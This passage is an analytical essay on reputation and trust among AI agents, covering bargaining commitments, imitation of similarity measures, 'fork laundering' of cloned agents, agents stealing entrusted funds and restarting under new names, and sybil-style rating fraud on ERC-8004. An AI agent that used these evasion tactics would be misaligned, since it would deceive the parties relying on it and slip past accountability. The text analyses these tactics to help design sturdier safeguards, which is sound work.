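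Two agents can end up fighting even if neither means to bully the other, because they may have committed to different ideas of fairness. Suppose they have $10 to divide, but the second can use at most $5. The Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of their gains, gives them $5 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could get, which is $6.67 for the first and $3.33 for the second. If the first agent has committed to fight for its Kalai–Smorodinsky share, and the second has committed to punish any demand above the Nash share, they will fight.

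One critic replied that only foolish agents would get into such a race. If someone demands $6 of a $10 pie that ought to be split equally, and threatens to leave both with nothing if refused, the critic would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demand then earns just under $5 on average, less than an equal split, so the bully gains nothing by committing earlier. The same method works for a demand of $9, which the critic would accept slightly less than 5/9 of the time.

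The first researcher agreed that sensible agents would probably behave in roughly this way, but doubted that everyone would build sensible agents. Another participant, who had worked on the problem since 2009, didn't know how to turn the reply into a general decision theory, and the critic conceded that a structural problem remained. The reply also depends on both sides recognising the same split as fair, and the two bargaining rules show how they might disagree.

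A different objection is that a commitment has no effect on someone who never learns of it. In a game of chicken, there is no point in throwing out your steering wheel if the other driver is blindfolded. But choosing to wear a blindfold is itself a commitment to act on whatever one already believes, and two blindfolded drivers can still crash.

Most observers can follow another agent's reasoning only in part. If they catch agent A bluffing, they may also doubt the threats of a similar agent B, even though B means them. B could restore its credibility by publicly binding itself to carry them out. Shared distrust might then reduce bluffing among similar agents but push the sincere ones into the race to make binding commitments.

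### Imitation, separation and new names

If sellers relied on a published measure of similarity, buyers would have reasons to change how similar they look. For example, unreliable buyers who pay 20% of the time could copy the features the measure records in a group of 90 reliable buyers who pay 95% of the time. A seller who needs at least a 60% chance of payment would keep shipping to the whole group until the 79th imitator joined, and would then turn everyone away.

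Imitating software may require little more than copying it. *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) describes "fork laundering", in which someone clones a trusted AI agent, modifies the clone, and benefits from its resemblance to the original. The altered copy of the purchasing program would be a mild example.

Reliable buyers would want to distinguish themselves before the imitators ruined their reputation. Neeman and colleagues cite work by Zhang showing that high-quality firms have an incentive to drop a country-of-origin label that worse firms also use. This can improve the label's reputation, because the worse firms then have less to exploit. Separation can also deter selfish members from defecting, if the resulting groups are small enough. If the 100 members of S split into recognisable groups of five, a defector's own loss would rise from 0.1 to 2.

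A mark that distinguishes an agent from defectors is useful only if defectors find it hard to copy, and it should reflect a difference in conduct. If similarity is measured by comparing compressed files, a buyer who shares A's program could escape A's bad reputation just by adding random, unused characters to the file.

An agent can also abandon its own identity. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that can steal what its customers entrust to it and start again under a new one. A better reputation gives the agent more to lose by stealing, but it also brings in more money to steal.

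Suppose the agent earns a 10% fee on the money it handles and could steal 80% of it. If its reputation changes very slowly and the agent values each period at 90% of the one before, honest service is worth 100% of one period's volume, more than the agent could steal. If the agent values each period at only 80% of the one before, honest service is worth 50%, so theft becomes more tempting as its reputation grows. The prospect of earning again under a new name makes theft more attractive in both cases.

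Gatta and colleagues consider requiring the agent to deposit a stake that it forfeits if it steals. In the second case, a stake of 40% of the volume would cut the proceeds of theft to 40%, below the 50% from honest service, ignoring the cost of tying up the money and the value of starting again. They also find that, other things equal, an established agent is more tempted to steal if it can keep its old name with a lower score than if it must start from nothing. A new name still puts an agent at a disadvantage if customers are wary of agents without a record.

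That wariness also affects honest newcomers. Hu and colleagues recount a result by Friedman and Resnick that when new names are free, no arrangement does better than making every newcomer pay dues before others trust it. Sellers could direct their distrust more accurately if a similarity measure could recognise the old procedure under the new name. The measure would have to compare how the programs decide, since the name and wallet are the easiest things to change.

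### Reputation systems for AI agents

Hu and colleagues argue that reputation can't govern agents built on language models. They list eight conditions that a working reputation system needs, including a lasting identity, consistent conduct, a barrier to changing names, and an agent to whom punishment matters. An AI agent combines a model, instructions, tools and a memory, and its operator can replace any of them while keeping the agent's name. It can also exist in thousands of copies. Hu and colleagues argue that punishment can't teach it anything lasting, because its weights are fixed after training and its operator can wipe its memory.

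Hu and colleagues apply this criticism to several proposals, including one to give AI agents permanent identifiers like the tail numbers on aircraft. They object that an aircraft stays physically the same unless someone does work that leaves traces and requires a new certificate, whereas an operator can swap an agent's model unnoticed. They make a similar objection to ERC-8004, a standard for registering agents on public blockchains and recording ratings of them. The standard ties an agent's ratings to a digital wallet, so the ratings survive even if the software behind the wallet changes completely.

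The early record of ERC-8004 is poor. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li et al., 2026) examined every rating on three blockchains up to mid-May 2026. On each blockchain, at least 98.7% of the ratings came without evidence of a payment or a task. For the typical agent rated on a scale of 0 to 100, one more perfect rating was enough to raise its score above 90. Submitting that rating cost about five cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two.

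Xiong and colleagues also traced where reviewers' accounts got their first funds, and treated reviewers with a common funder as probably coordinated:

| Blockchain | Reviewers flagged as coordinated | Rated agents left with no ratings once those reviewers are removed |
|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 73.5% | 15.8% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 59.2% | 77.9% |
| Base | 90.6% | 86.8% |

A common funder doesn't prove that reviewers colluded, but Xiong and colleagues also found groups of reviewers giving the same scores and tags to one agent after another. These results show that ratings are unreliable when almost anyone can submit them for pennies, not that every reputation system for AI agents must fail. Xiong and colleagues recommend repairs, such as requiring proof of a transaction and making influence more expensive when more money is at stake. *AgentValve* (2026) proposes a network of trust in which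 a group can't increase the total amount that honest agents will risk on it by creating extra identities.

Even with better evidence, an agent could build a misleading record. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), which favours reputation systems, warns that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. It suggests replacing the single score with separate credentials for different kinds of work. A seller with a large order could then ignore a buyer's long record of small payments.

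The claim that AI agents can't respond to sanctions seems too strong. An agent doesn't need to learn from its own punishment if it can foresee the loss. Several language models cooperated at high similarity scores without having been penalized for defecting. The operator can also foresee the loss and choose a more reliable agent. Hu and colleagues reply that operators become harder to hold responsible as agents delegate to other agents, and that some agents may eventually have no operator. This is a good reason to doubt that reputation deters defection in those cases, but a weaker one where a company sells the agent under its own name.

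They also treat easy copying only as a weakness. But if a seller can verify that two agents run the same model with the same instructions and tools, one agent's default is unusually good evidence that the other will default too. Hu and colleagues cite the 2025 AI Agent Index, which found that most of the agents it covered relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini. A selfish agent in a group that large would bear almost none of the distrust it caused, but the companies behind those models could bear a great deal of it.

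Hu and colleagues would rather constrain and monitor agents as they act than rate them afterwards. One of their proposals is to cryptographically bind an agent's identity to its model, instructions, tools and memory, so that changing any of them triggers a new evaluation and resets the agent's reputation. They acknowledge that nobody has settled how large a change makes a new configuration. If every edit reset the record, A could erase its default by adding a comment to its code. But if small edits didn't count, the altered copy could keep A's good reputation while refusing to pay any bill above $900.
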